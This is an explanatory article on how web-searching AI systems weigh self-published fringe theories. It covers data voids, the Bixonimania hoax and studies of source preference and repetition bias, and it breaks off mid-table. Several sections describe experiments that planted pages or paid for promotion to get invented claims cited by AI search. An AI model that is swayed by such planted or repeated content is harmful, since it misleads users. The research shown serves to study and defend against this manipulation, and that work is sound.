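# How AI systems that search the web should weigh self-referential fringe theories

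## What a self-referential framework is and how AI search handles documents

A retrieval-using AI system is a language model that fetches documents, usually from the web, and bases its answer on them. ChatGPT's web search, Claude's search tool and Google's AI Overviews are examples. A self-referential framework is a theory whose terms, evidence and endorsements come almost entirely from its founder and a small circle of co-authors, followers and outlets that depend on the founder.

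Such theories are much older than AI search. The American writer Martin Gardner surveyed them in a 1952 book, and the blog post *Gardner on Pseudo-scientists* (2010) quotes its introduction at length. His examples ranged from astronomy and physics to medicine and psychiatry. In Gardner's day, readers had to seek out this literature, and most working scientists never encountered it. Search engines remove that effort. AI systems that use retrieval also condense many documents into a few paragraphs, and readers may not notice that most of those documents have the same author.

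### From question to cited answer

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual pipeline. The system rewrites the user's question into search queries, a search backend fetches candidate pages, a ranking component scores them, and a language model writes a cited answer from the remaining passages. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied these steps in daily use by analysing 171,264 conversations, with search logs, donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

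The model first has to decide whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, Claude searches when a request depends on current information or on something outside its training data, and answers directly on established facts and science fundamentals. A general physics question may therefore not trigger a search, while a question containing an unfamiliar coined name probably will. Models vary widely in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 2.81 to 3.50 on the prompts where it chose to search, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

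The system then rewrites the user's prompt into search queries. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts in the logs had more than 20 terms, and almost all the resulting queries had fewer than 10 to 15. One prompt usually produces several queries. Google calls this "query fan-out" and gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The system may search at the same time for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek also send queries in parallel batches, while Claude sends one at a time over more rounds.

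The search backend then returns only a few pages per query. ChatGPT received about 14, Claude and Grok about 9, and DeepSeek about 5. Over all the queries for one prompt, ChatGPT received roughly 43 pages, Grok 41, Claude 17 and DeepSeek 14. A founder with a dozen documents online could therefore supply most of the pages Claude or DeepSeek receives, provided the queries contain the framework's name. The backends also favour different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's and Grok's results but never appeared in Claude's.

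Ranking usually has two stages. A fast method fetches candidates, then a slower, more powerful model rescores them (*A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models*, 2025). Much of the score depends on relevance to the query. Liu and colleagues add credibility as a second criterion. Google bases its AI answers on the same ranking and quality systems as its ordinary search. None of these descriptions mentions a check on whether two highly ranked pages come from the same person.

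The system cites only some of the ranked pages. DeepSeek cited 34.1% of the pages it received, Claude 19.9%, ChatGPT 13.3% and Grok 1.8%. The cited pages tended to come from more popular sites, as ranked by Tranco, than the fetched pages as a whole. A site's popularity is weak evidence about any single document on it, because a founder's paper on a large public repository has the same web domain as every other paper there.

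In the last step, the model writes the answer, and its citations show only part of what it drew on. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were based on pages that the system had fetched but never cited. Upwards of 15% to 20% matched no fetched page and may have come from the model's memory.

Even when an AI system cites a source, it can distort the source or choose one of the wrong type. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models and compared 761,495 citations with the pages behind them. In 30.6% of cases the answer distorted the page. In 27.1% the page was the wrong type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of the citations and research papers 8.8%. Models that did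 well on one measure often did badly on the other. A Claude Haiku model distorted only 12.3% of its sources but chose unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time, while GPT-5 distorted 42.3% and chose unsuitable ones 8.0% of the time.

Neither measure would detect a self-referential framework. A model counts as faithful if it accurately reports what the founder wrote. Seo and colleagues rate the type of publication rather than its author's ties, so a founder's own paper would probably be classified as research.

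### The four marks

A theory counts as a self-referential framework when it has four marks together. Each of them is common on its own.

The first is a vocabulary whose central terms were invented by the founder and are used by nobody outside the circle. Gardner listed the habit of coining terms among the signs of what he called the pseudo-scientist. Scientists in every field also coin terms, so the test is whether people outside the circle have adopted them.

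The evidence and the endorsements also come from the same group of people. The typical founder Gardner described lectured to organisations he had founded and wrote for journals he might also edit. Modern equivalents, such as an online journal or an institute with a website and two fellows, cost less to set up.

Third, in each of the documents, the citations for claims peculiar to the framework lead back to the founder's earlier work. The reference lists may well include famous outside papers, but these support the standard facts the framework starts from.

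Finally, no independent source has repeated the experiment, checked the proof or reviewed the argument. A source is independent if it could have reached a different verdict and does not rely on the circle for its judgement. Without such a check, a theory is unvalidated but not necessarily false.

The four marks deliberately leave out internal consistency, because a consistent theory can still be wrong. Gardner observed that in the work of the more capable founders, the parts "usually fit together beautifully, like a jig-saw puzzle", and every objection has a prepared answer. The marks also leave out Gardner's psychological portrait of the founder, which centred on paranoia, because a founder's temperament has no bearing on whether a calculation is correct.

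Lists of this sort have a poor record in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) notes that there is much more agreement on particular cases of pseudoscience than on general criteria for it. Gardner himself came to a similar view. The philosopher Bradley Monton, writing in 2001, quotes him calling pseudoscience a vague part of a continuum without sharp boundaries. Gardner split this continuum into four bands, from beliefs that all scientists find preposterous to open conjectures by scientists. The four marks avoid some of this difficulty because they describe where a theory's support comes from, which can mostly be checked by looking up names, and don't try to separate science from pseudoscience. Some cases are still borderline, because a "small circle" has no exact size.

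### Cases that look similar

A minority view has few supporters, but they reached it independently and defend it against opponents who respond. A fringe view departs sharply from the prevailing view in its field and has little support there, so the term describes a view's content and popularity. Self-reference is about where the support comes from. A framework can therefore be self-referential without contradicting anyone, for instance if it only redescribes known results in new words.

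In search results alone, a hoax looks the same as a sincere framework, because each is a new term with one origin and no test. The difference is that a hoaxer knows the claim is false, while a sincere founder may turn out to be right. In one hoax, Liu and colleagues invented a concept with no earlier presence on the web and published articles about it on ordinary public platforms. Within seven days, 8 of 10 AI-search platforms cited those articles.

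Young research fields are harder to tell apart from self-referential frameworks because their few members use new words and cite one another, having nobody else to cite. In the early 1950s Gardner placed the expanding universe among working hypotheses that were still highly debatable for lack of data. In Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002), Michael Shermer moved it to the theories that are almost certainly true. Unlike a self-referential framework, a young field has rival groups and newcomers who are independent of the originator. Author lists over several years usually show this difference, though a single set of search results may not.

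A true result may bear all four marks if nobody has read it. Suppose a mathematician working alone posts a correct proof in a private notation and nobody opens the file. A competent reader or a proof-checking program could verify the proof from the document alone, which is not true of other unvalidated work. Once someone does this, the fourth mark no longer applies, whatever the author's reputation.

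### Name queries and topic queries

How much space an answer should give a framework depends on what the user asked. A name query uses the framework's name or vocabulary, while a topic query asks a general question about the subject without mentioning the framework. Cyrus Teed, one of Gardner's cases, taught that humanity lives on the inside of a hollow Earth. "What was Cyrus Teed's theory?" is a name query, and "What is inside the Earth?" is a topic query.

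A user who sends a name query wants a description of the theory. The founder's writings are the best source for what it claims, so the answer has to draw on them, but it also has to state what everyone else thinks of the theory. An answer to a topic query doesn't owe the framework any coverage. An answer about the Earth's interior should leave Teed out, however many pages his followers write. Wikipedia's editors make much the same distinction. Their guideline, which CAPipedia's *Fringe theories* reproduces, reserves extensive treatment for an article about the idea itself, where editors must make clear how the idea relates to the majority view.

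Name queries are also the most likely to be data voids, search terms with so few relevant pages that whoever writes those pages controls the results.

A search that starts with a topic can turn into a search for a name partway through. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* contains a harmless example. A researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT first searches for CCR8 drug development in general. After reading the results, it searches for "CHS-114 conference 2025", using a drug name that was not in the question. Amani and colleagues found the same pattern across their logs. Over successive rounds, the queries became more specific about dates, places and named things, and took more of their terms from earlier results, although the researchers could not always tell such terms from ones in the model's memory.

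When a framework is self-referential, finding a single founder's page in the first round of search could lead the system to use the coined name in its second query, which would then return mostly the circle's own documents. A system meant to treat the two kinds of query differently should therefore go by the user's question, not the last query it sent.

### An invented example: Theory T

Theory T is a hypothetical example, as are its founder, supporters and critic. It is a physics theory with its own vocabulary, and nobody outside its circle has tested it. When a user asks about it, an AI system searches the web and finds 12 documents. Seven are preprints, which are papers made public before peer review.

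| Documents | Origin | Position on T |
|---|---|---|
| 7 preprints | The founder | Support |
| 3 papers | Two associates, in a journal the founder edits | Support |
| 1 web page | Summary of the preprints and papers | Supports |
| 1 post | A physicist outside the circle | Criticises |

Eleven documents favour T and one opposes it. But the first ten come from three people, two of whom publish under the founder's editorship, and the web page's judgement is based on those ten, regardless of who wrote the page. The effective number of independent sources in favour is therefore much smaller than eleven. The physicist is the only author in the set who could easily have reached either conclusion, but could still be wrong, since a critical post is not an experiment and may rest on a misreading.

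The user may never see the critical post. At DeepSeek's average rate, a system would cite about four of the twelve documents. If it picked four at random, it would leave out the critical post with probability 8/12. At Claude's rate of about two citations, that probability would be 10/12. Real systems do not pick at random, so these numbers are only a baseline, but they show that an answer about T could easily cite only supporting documents.

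The system can make two errors with T. It can present T as established, in a paragraph that opens with "research shows" and accurately reports four real papers. Or, when T is sound, it can leave T out of an answer to a name query or dismiss it as pseudoscience. The second error tends to persist, since a physicist who never hears of T will not test it.

A crude fix for either error causes the other. Filtering removes a source altogether. If a system filtered out everything without outside support, it would avoid presenting T as established, but it would also remove the unread proof. Counting all documents equally protects the proof but gives T eleven votes. Discounting keeps a source in view but lowers its influence on the answer. If a user asked what Theory T is, a system that discounts could describe the theory's claims as the founder's, mention that the published support comes from the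 founder and two associates, report the physicist's objection, and add that it found no independent test.

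## How a self-published theory gets into an AI answer

The twelve documents about Theory T can reach an AI system without approval from anyone outside the circle. The founder uploads the preprints to a public repository, a search engine indexes them, and a user asks about the theory by name. That name mostly determines how many other pages compete with the founder's in the search results.

### Why a coined term creates a data void

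Search engines do well on popular subjects because they have many pages to choose from and a long record of earlier searches, both of which are missing in a data void. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the harmless example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. Google and Bing both showed counts of tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of listings that weather, property and directory sites generate for every town in the country. Bing received so few searches for it in February 2018 that the researchers thought they had probably made them all themselves. They concluded that one person with a new website could fairly easily change the first page of results under these conditions. That page matters because less than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the next one.

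A coined term is a more extreme case because no pages use it at first. After that, the only people who use it are the theory's circle and those responding to them. Physicists whose results contradict Theory T published them in standard vocabulary, so their papers don't match a search for T's terms. A search for the founder's word for gravity may return only the founder's pages, even if the system can find thousands of sound papers on gravity.

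Golebiewski and boyd documented the same effect with "black on white crime", a phrase that nobody outside white supremacist communities used on websites. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people in a Charleston church in 2015, wrote that he had typed it into Google and found a white supremacist site. News coverage of the murders later brought other pages into the results, and white nationalists moved on to a new phrase. A physics theory is far less sinister, but search works the same way for it. Only pages that use a term can appear in its results, so a founder who renames a theory starts again with empty results, whether or not that was the purpose.

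In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that the people spreading coined terms wanted to surround them with enough material to draw curious readers in, not to become famous for inventing them. Founders of theories usually do want the credit, but their preprints, journals and websites can also draw in a reader who follows the links.

Golebiewski and boyd say that removing the pages would not help much, because similar ones can easily replace them. They recommend ensuring that good material exists under the same search term. For an obscure theory, this requires an expert to spend time criticising something almost nobody has heard of, which few experts will do.

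Data voids seem to be uncommon among searches in general. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found few in its sample, although the researchers consider their figure a lower bound, partly because Google has worked on the reliability of its rankings and other search engines may do worse. However, a figure for searches in general is little help in estimating how common data voids are among name queries.

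On an ordinary results page, a reader can see when the hits are all blogs and fringe forums. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that an AI's written answer hides this warning sign. To measure the effect, they constructed 56 data voids in five subject areas, published a single web page for each, and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

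Content from the planted pages appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always with a link. The models attached a warning to only 26.8% of the content they cited or used. Sceptical wording reduced the success rate slightly, and the researchers found no large difference between the three models. So one page is sometimes enough, though usually it wasn't. All the questions contained the terms of the data void, which makes them name queries. Guerra and colleagues deliberately left out broad questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, so the 31% figure can't be applied to topic queries.

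### From public post to citation

A founder doesn't need an established website either, because AI search often cites sites where anyone can post. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked ten AI search platforms, six of them Chinese, the same questions about products, technical documentation, news and matters of opinion. They collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 web domains. The share of a platform's citations that went to the twenty most-cited domains ranged from 20.5% at DeepSeek to 70.8% at Baidu's Wenxin. On average, about eight of a platform's ten most-cited domains accepted posts from ordinary users.

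The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited domains. The barriers to both steps were low or medium on 15 platforms, and 18 platforms reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Liu and colleagues call this a "citation-governance gap", in which the publishing site applies its own rules about what people may post and the AI company separately decides which posts to present as evidence. None of the study's questions was about scientific theory, so the mix of sites may differ for physics or medicine.

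The invented concept in the hoax mentioned earlier was one of three topics the same team tested. The researchers published an article on each topic on nine publishing platforms, 27 articles in all, and planted distinctive phrases and figures so they could recognise the content in later answers. The percentages below cover only the answers an AI platform gave on a topic from the day it first cited an article on that topic.

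| Topic | Platforms that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating planted details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a subject with existing coverage | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Over the first seven days after publication, including the days before any citation appeared, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

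The weak result for the opinion topic is consistent with the idea that existing pages dilute new ones. But the invented product did much worse than the invented concept, even though neither had earlier coverage. Liu and colleagues note that they can't single out a cause because the subject, the amount of competition and the type of question all changed together. The invented concept's result was not a fluke, though. When they repeated the test with ten more invented topics, nine appeared in answers, and 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited the planted posts.

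A founder with many documents may collect more citations than a founder with one. A topic with one article on a Chinese publishing platform collected 24 citations across the ten AI platforms, while a topic with 20 articles collected 128. That is about five times the citations for twenty times the articles, but the comparison is rough because each number of articles belonged to a different topic. AI answers also lag behind changes to the web. After the team deleted its 27 original articles, citations fell but did not stop, and ByteDance's Doubao was still citing deleted pages four days later, on the last day of measurement.

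Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that anyone can reliably control arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. Most of their topics were new or obscure. A citation also does not mean the answer endorsed the page or that a reader believed it. The articles were short, readable pieces that the researchers drafted with ChatGPT and laid out to suit AI search, so a founder's forty-page derivation might do worse. The percentages date from March and April 2026 and will change as the platforms change.

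One small test involved something closer to a scientific theory. The researchers made up an imaging technique and paid a commercial promoter to publicise it. The promoter published 13 posts, and within an hour of the last one, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. The test covered only one purchase and one platform, so it can't show how often this works.

### AI-written pages among the sources

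Language models now also write many of the pages that AI search cites. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real user questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. The detection program Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

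The true share is probably higher, because when the researchers tested Pangram, it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written and made no errors on 200 human-written texts. Nearly all the AI-generated pages (97.1%) came from outside the 25 most-cited domains. A system that used only those domains would avoid most AI-generated pages, but it would also lose most of the human-written web. Allaham and Diakopoulos add that AI-written text is not necessarily poor, and they did not check whether the pages were accurate.

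The 16% figure isn't based on a separate count of theories, so it doesn't measure how many self-referential frameworks have AI-written papers. Such papers will probably become more common, though, because they now take less work to write. A founder in Gardner's day had to write every page, but a language model can now turn a rough idea into a paper with an abstract, equations and a reference list, and produce several more on request. It can also write a summary page, like the one among the documents on Theory T, that readers may mistake for evidence of outside interest.

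Collins, Grote and colleagues argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) that people outside a field have few reliable signs of expertise and often judge by how fluent the writing is. A language model can write fluently about any theory, sound or not, so polished writing is now weaker evidence of expertise.

### Bixonimania, an invented disease

Bixonimania, a fictional skin condition, is the best-documented case of an invented idea passing from self-published papers into AI answers. Its symptoms were sore eyes and pink eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up with her team. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a language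 model.

The team began publicising the fake disease in early 2024, with two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by Chris Stokel-Walker in Nature. One of the papers, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May. Its four invented authors were Izgubljenovic (the lead author, whose full name translates roughly as "lying loser"), Skanesson, Thurberg and Deep.

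The paper has the usual sections of a clinical trial, including statistical tests and a statement of ethical approval, but anyone who read it closely would have seen that it was fake. It describes the participants as "fifty made-up individuals", and its funding section thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". It also defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and sorts patients into Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI.

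A less obvious warning is in the reference list, where three of the nine entries have bixonimania in their titles and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had released the word. To a reader or program that only scans the list, the disease already seems to have a literature.

Chatbots soon began describing the disease to users. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Copilot's answer came before the May paper, so it must have relied on the blog posts or the other preprint. Because the answer came so soon after the first posts, live web search is a more likely explanation than training, which usually takes months.

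How users asked made a difference. Some of these answers followed questions about bixonimania by name, and others followed topic queries about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In Osmanovic Thunström's tests, a chatbot that received only the symptoms first suggested ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Many other pages discuss pink eyelids, and they competed with the hoax until the conversation narrowed to the details that matched it.

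In November 2024 the disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Its discussion describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and adds that research on the mechanism is under way. That sentence comes directly after remarks on screen time, which the study's own data had associated with more severe cases, so the invented disease looks like an explanation for a real finding.

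Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, but she doesn't describe comparing answers from before and after the article appeared, and the chatbots had already repeated the hoax months earlier.

The hoax spread much faster than it was corrected. The editor-in-chief of Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors had lost confidence in the work because of three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagreed with the decision. On 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting the preprint, the preprint server replaced it with a withdrawal statement, *Withdrawn*, under the names of Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. By then the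 hoax was well known, and bixonimania has since gained a Wikipedia page. Outsiders filled the data void by writing about the term, as happened with the phrase Roof searched for.

A self-referential framework would be harder to catch than an invented disease, because its papers contain no jokes, its authors exist, and no researcher is waiting to reveal a hoax. A journal editor can retract an article for citing a disease that someone admits inventing, but has no comparable reason to retract one for citing an untested theory.

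### How repetition can look like verification

The Cureus article repeated a claim from an earlier document without testing whether bixonimania exists, and readers could mistake this for confirmation. The same thing can happen with a real theory. If an associate cites the founder's preprint, a website summarises the associate's paper and a blogger links to the website, a search for the theory's name returns four pages, although only the founder has examined the evidence. The repetition gives models more pages to retrieve, but how they respond to a claim that many pages repeat is a separate question.

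An article debunking a false claim may help keep that claim in AI answers. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place at an invented contest in South Dakota. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google's AI answers and ChatGPT repeated the ranking within 24 hours. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article about a later contest she had supposedly won, but the AI answer still named Germain. He guesses that this was because more pages covered his version, including his own BBC article explaining that the story was false.

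This is one anecdote with an untested explanation, but Golebiewski and boyd saw something similar in ordinary search. After the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, agitators tried to link the gunman to the left-wing Antifa movement. Newsweek attributed the claim to far-right media in its headline, but search results cut the headline off before the attribution. Golebiewski and boyd concluded that headlines meant to refute a rumour can help spread it.

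Publishing a page does not guarantee that an AI system will find it. Liu and colleagues put 40 posts about an obscure place on a self-hosted WordPress site, and no AI platform cited any of them within a week. Germain's test succeeded, but the two tests differed in subject, website and AI platforms, so nobody can say which difference mattered.

### When a model is told to trust its sources

In all these cases the system could still have rejected what it found, but Collins and colleagues removed that possibility. They took their material from viXra, a repository for alternative science papers whose name is arXiv, the standard physics preprint server, spelled backwards. Two physicists on the team chose ten viXra papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. The team loaded each set into a custom version of GPT-5.1,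 OpenAI's model at the time, and switched off its internet access.

The result depended on what the team told the custom versions to do: treat the ten papers as authoritative, not compare them with mainstream work, and leave out references that would lead back to viXra. The physicists then asked five questions about the constant and six about gravitational waves, and each marked the answers out of ten for correctness.

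The ordinary GPT-5.1 received marks between 6 and 10, while the custom versions scored close to zero. On gravitational waves, the two physicists' marks averaged 7.9 for the ordinary model and 1.4 for the custom one. When asked whether the LIGO observatory had detected gravitational waves, the custom model said yes, but added that the signals were best understood as vacuum waves, not distortions of spacetime. The team members who were not physicists could not tell the good answers from the bad ones without help.

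The custom model also presented conflicting papers as if they agreed. The papers derive the fine structure constant in ten different ways, from sphere packing to knots in spacetime, but the model's answer described the constant as "consistently derived from deeper laws" across "the literature". An answer based on an ordinary search for a framework's name could include the same misleading phrase if all the papers returned came from the circle.

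The experiment shows how a fluent model behaves when it is told to trust a set of papers instead of weighing them as sources, but it does not show that a model would accept the same papers if it found them on the open web. Collins and colleagues themselves expect ordinary models to follow mainstream science most of the time, because mainstream work dominates the internet in technical subjects. Their main comparison was between the ordinary model and one given both the papers and the instructions to trust them. Because that comparison did not include a model given only the papers, the marks can't show how much of the damage the papers would have done alone.

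## How language models weigh conflicting sources

A system that retrieves all twelve documents on Theory T will find eleven that support it and one that criticises it. Collins and colleagues told their model which papers to believe, but in an ordinary search the model has to settle such a conflict itself. Since 2024, researchers have studied how models do this. They give models documents that disagree and change one feature at a time.

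### Relevance and signs of credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built an early test from real web pages. They had GPT-4 write disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and used Google to find pages on both sides. A model then read one passage arguing for yes and one arguing for no, and answered the question. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with the passage. They tested GPT-4, Claude v1 Instant and three open models.

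The researchers then edited the passages. Some edits added features that make a text more credible to people, such as scientific references, more information or an objective tone. Others made the passage match the question more closely, for example by adding an opening line that said which question the text was about. Compared with a baseline edit that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, the credibility edits made little difference to the win rate or lowered it. The relevance edits raised it substantially, although several of them barely changed the content.

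A name query about Theory T uses the founder's vocabulary, and so do the founder's pages. Those pages would therefore have an advantage over a physicist's post written in standard terms, even when the model is given both. But the models in this test are old, and they were given only the text of each passage, without a web address, so they could not have favoured a reputable site.

### The default ranking of source types

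Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested what happens when the model does see a source's name. The facts and sources were fictional so that models could not rely on memory. The researchers took tables describing 373 invented people, places, organisations and other entities, and changed one value at a time, such as a date of birth. This produced 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one detail, with both versions equally plausible. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals.

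Thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, had to choose between answer A and answer B. They had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers measured source preference as the difference between two probabilities:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user. The model's preference for the agency is the difference, 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes the effect of any other reason the model had for favouring A. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over all the pairs, and showed each pair in both orders because many models favour the first or the second table regardless of its contents.

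All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having none. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, while academic titles helped only slightly. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. The ranking stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models.

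The experiment did not include scientific journals. If models treat a journal as an institution, the associates' three papers on Theory T would outrank the physicist's post, even though the founder edits the journal. The founder's preprints and the post would rank about equally, since both come from individuals.

Real sites have a similar effect in live search. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They examined pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one. When the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically selected the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. In the searches for papers, models chose the same title and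 text 9 to 21 percentage points more often under a favoured site's name than under an avoided one's. A fringe theory's founder could gain a similar advantage by uploading preprints to a favoured repository.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) ran controlled tests of 12 models and found that the larger ones had stronger preferences among news outlets, journals and shops, so these preferences do not seem to be a weakness of small models. The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the paper was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. A journal that exists only for Theory T probably has no comparable reputation for models to learn.

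Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to discover its preferences. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly, the answer contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Wan and colleagues found little correlation between how convincing a model rated a passage and how often its answer agreed with that passage over a conflicting one.

### Majority and repetition

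Schuster and colleagues next set one government agency, the type of source models ranked highest, against social media users, who ranked near the bottom. They added support for the users' version in three ways and measured how much the models' source preference changed.

| Support for the users' version | Average shift in percentage points | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.90 | Users |
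| Two users named above a single table | 6.17 | Agency |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.04 | Users |

Judging by the other two rows, most of the shift in the first row seems to have come from the repeated text rather than a preference for the majority. Printing one user's table twice had almost as much effect as adding a second user with the same table, although a second copy adds no evidence. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. People show a similar bias, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They judge a statement more accurate after hearing it again.

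The researchers then told the models to assess each source's credibility, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the bias, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

If these results held for Theory T, the founder's seven preprints would influence a model much more than one would, even with the same name on all seven. A single page that listed the founder and both associates as supporters would influence it much less than their ten separate files. But the experiment used exact copies of short tables, whereas seven preprints would repeat the same claims in different words.

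### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues also reduced the bias by training Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models. They kept one copy of the model unchanged as the "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", on matched pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained two conflicting tables, and the other contained the same two tables with one of them repeated. The training minimised this quantity:

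loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student when repetition moves its answer away from the one the teacher gave without repetition. The researchers trained the student on 1,500 pairs of tables with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on new tables with government agencies and social media users, with an added prompt to consider credibility.

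When an agency conflicted with a table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 percentage points. The student model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the agency, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When an agency conflicted with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

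A model with this training should be less swayed by seven copies of one preprint. But the training did not teach it to recognise which sources depend on each other, so it could still treat the associates as independent of the founder. It would also keep the default ranking, which may favour the founder's journal. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked in their setting, and that they do not know whether the training works in realistic ones. A developer could also leave the model unchanged and attach a credibility score to each document.

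### What a model already believes, and what it reads first

These experiments used fictional facts, so the models' training gave no reason to favor either side. In practice, training makes some answers more probable than others before a model reads any sources. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on 12 models and found that an outside answer was more persuasive when the model already assigned it a high probability. They also found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

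A model is therefore likely to resist Theory T more where the theory contradicts textbook physics than where it makes claims in its own coined terms, because the model has learned nothing about those terms. This resistance does not test whether the theory is true, since the model would also resist a correct theory that contradicted textbook physics.

Models can also follow a single document that appears first over a majority that contradict it. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had six OpenAI models search for answers in four artificial webs with a total of 15,476 articles. Several articles supported each true claim. When they placed one false article at the top of the first results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. GPT-5 hardly searched more than before (6.61 tool calls per question instead of 6.45), and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. A small group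 of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, and they wrote each false article to fit the question's topic, so that close match may explain part of the effect. GPT-5 is also several generations old. Still, the result suggests that an answer about Theory T could depend more on whether the founder or the physicist comes first than on the eleven-to-one count.

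### How far the results apply to leading models

Schuster and colleagues tested only open models, which had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared two small open models with two of Google's commercial models. Each model read one or more news reports of a claim and judged whether the claim was true. The table shows what share of 80 false claims about invented people each model accepted.

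| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
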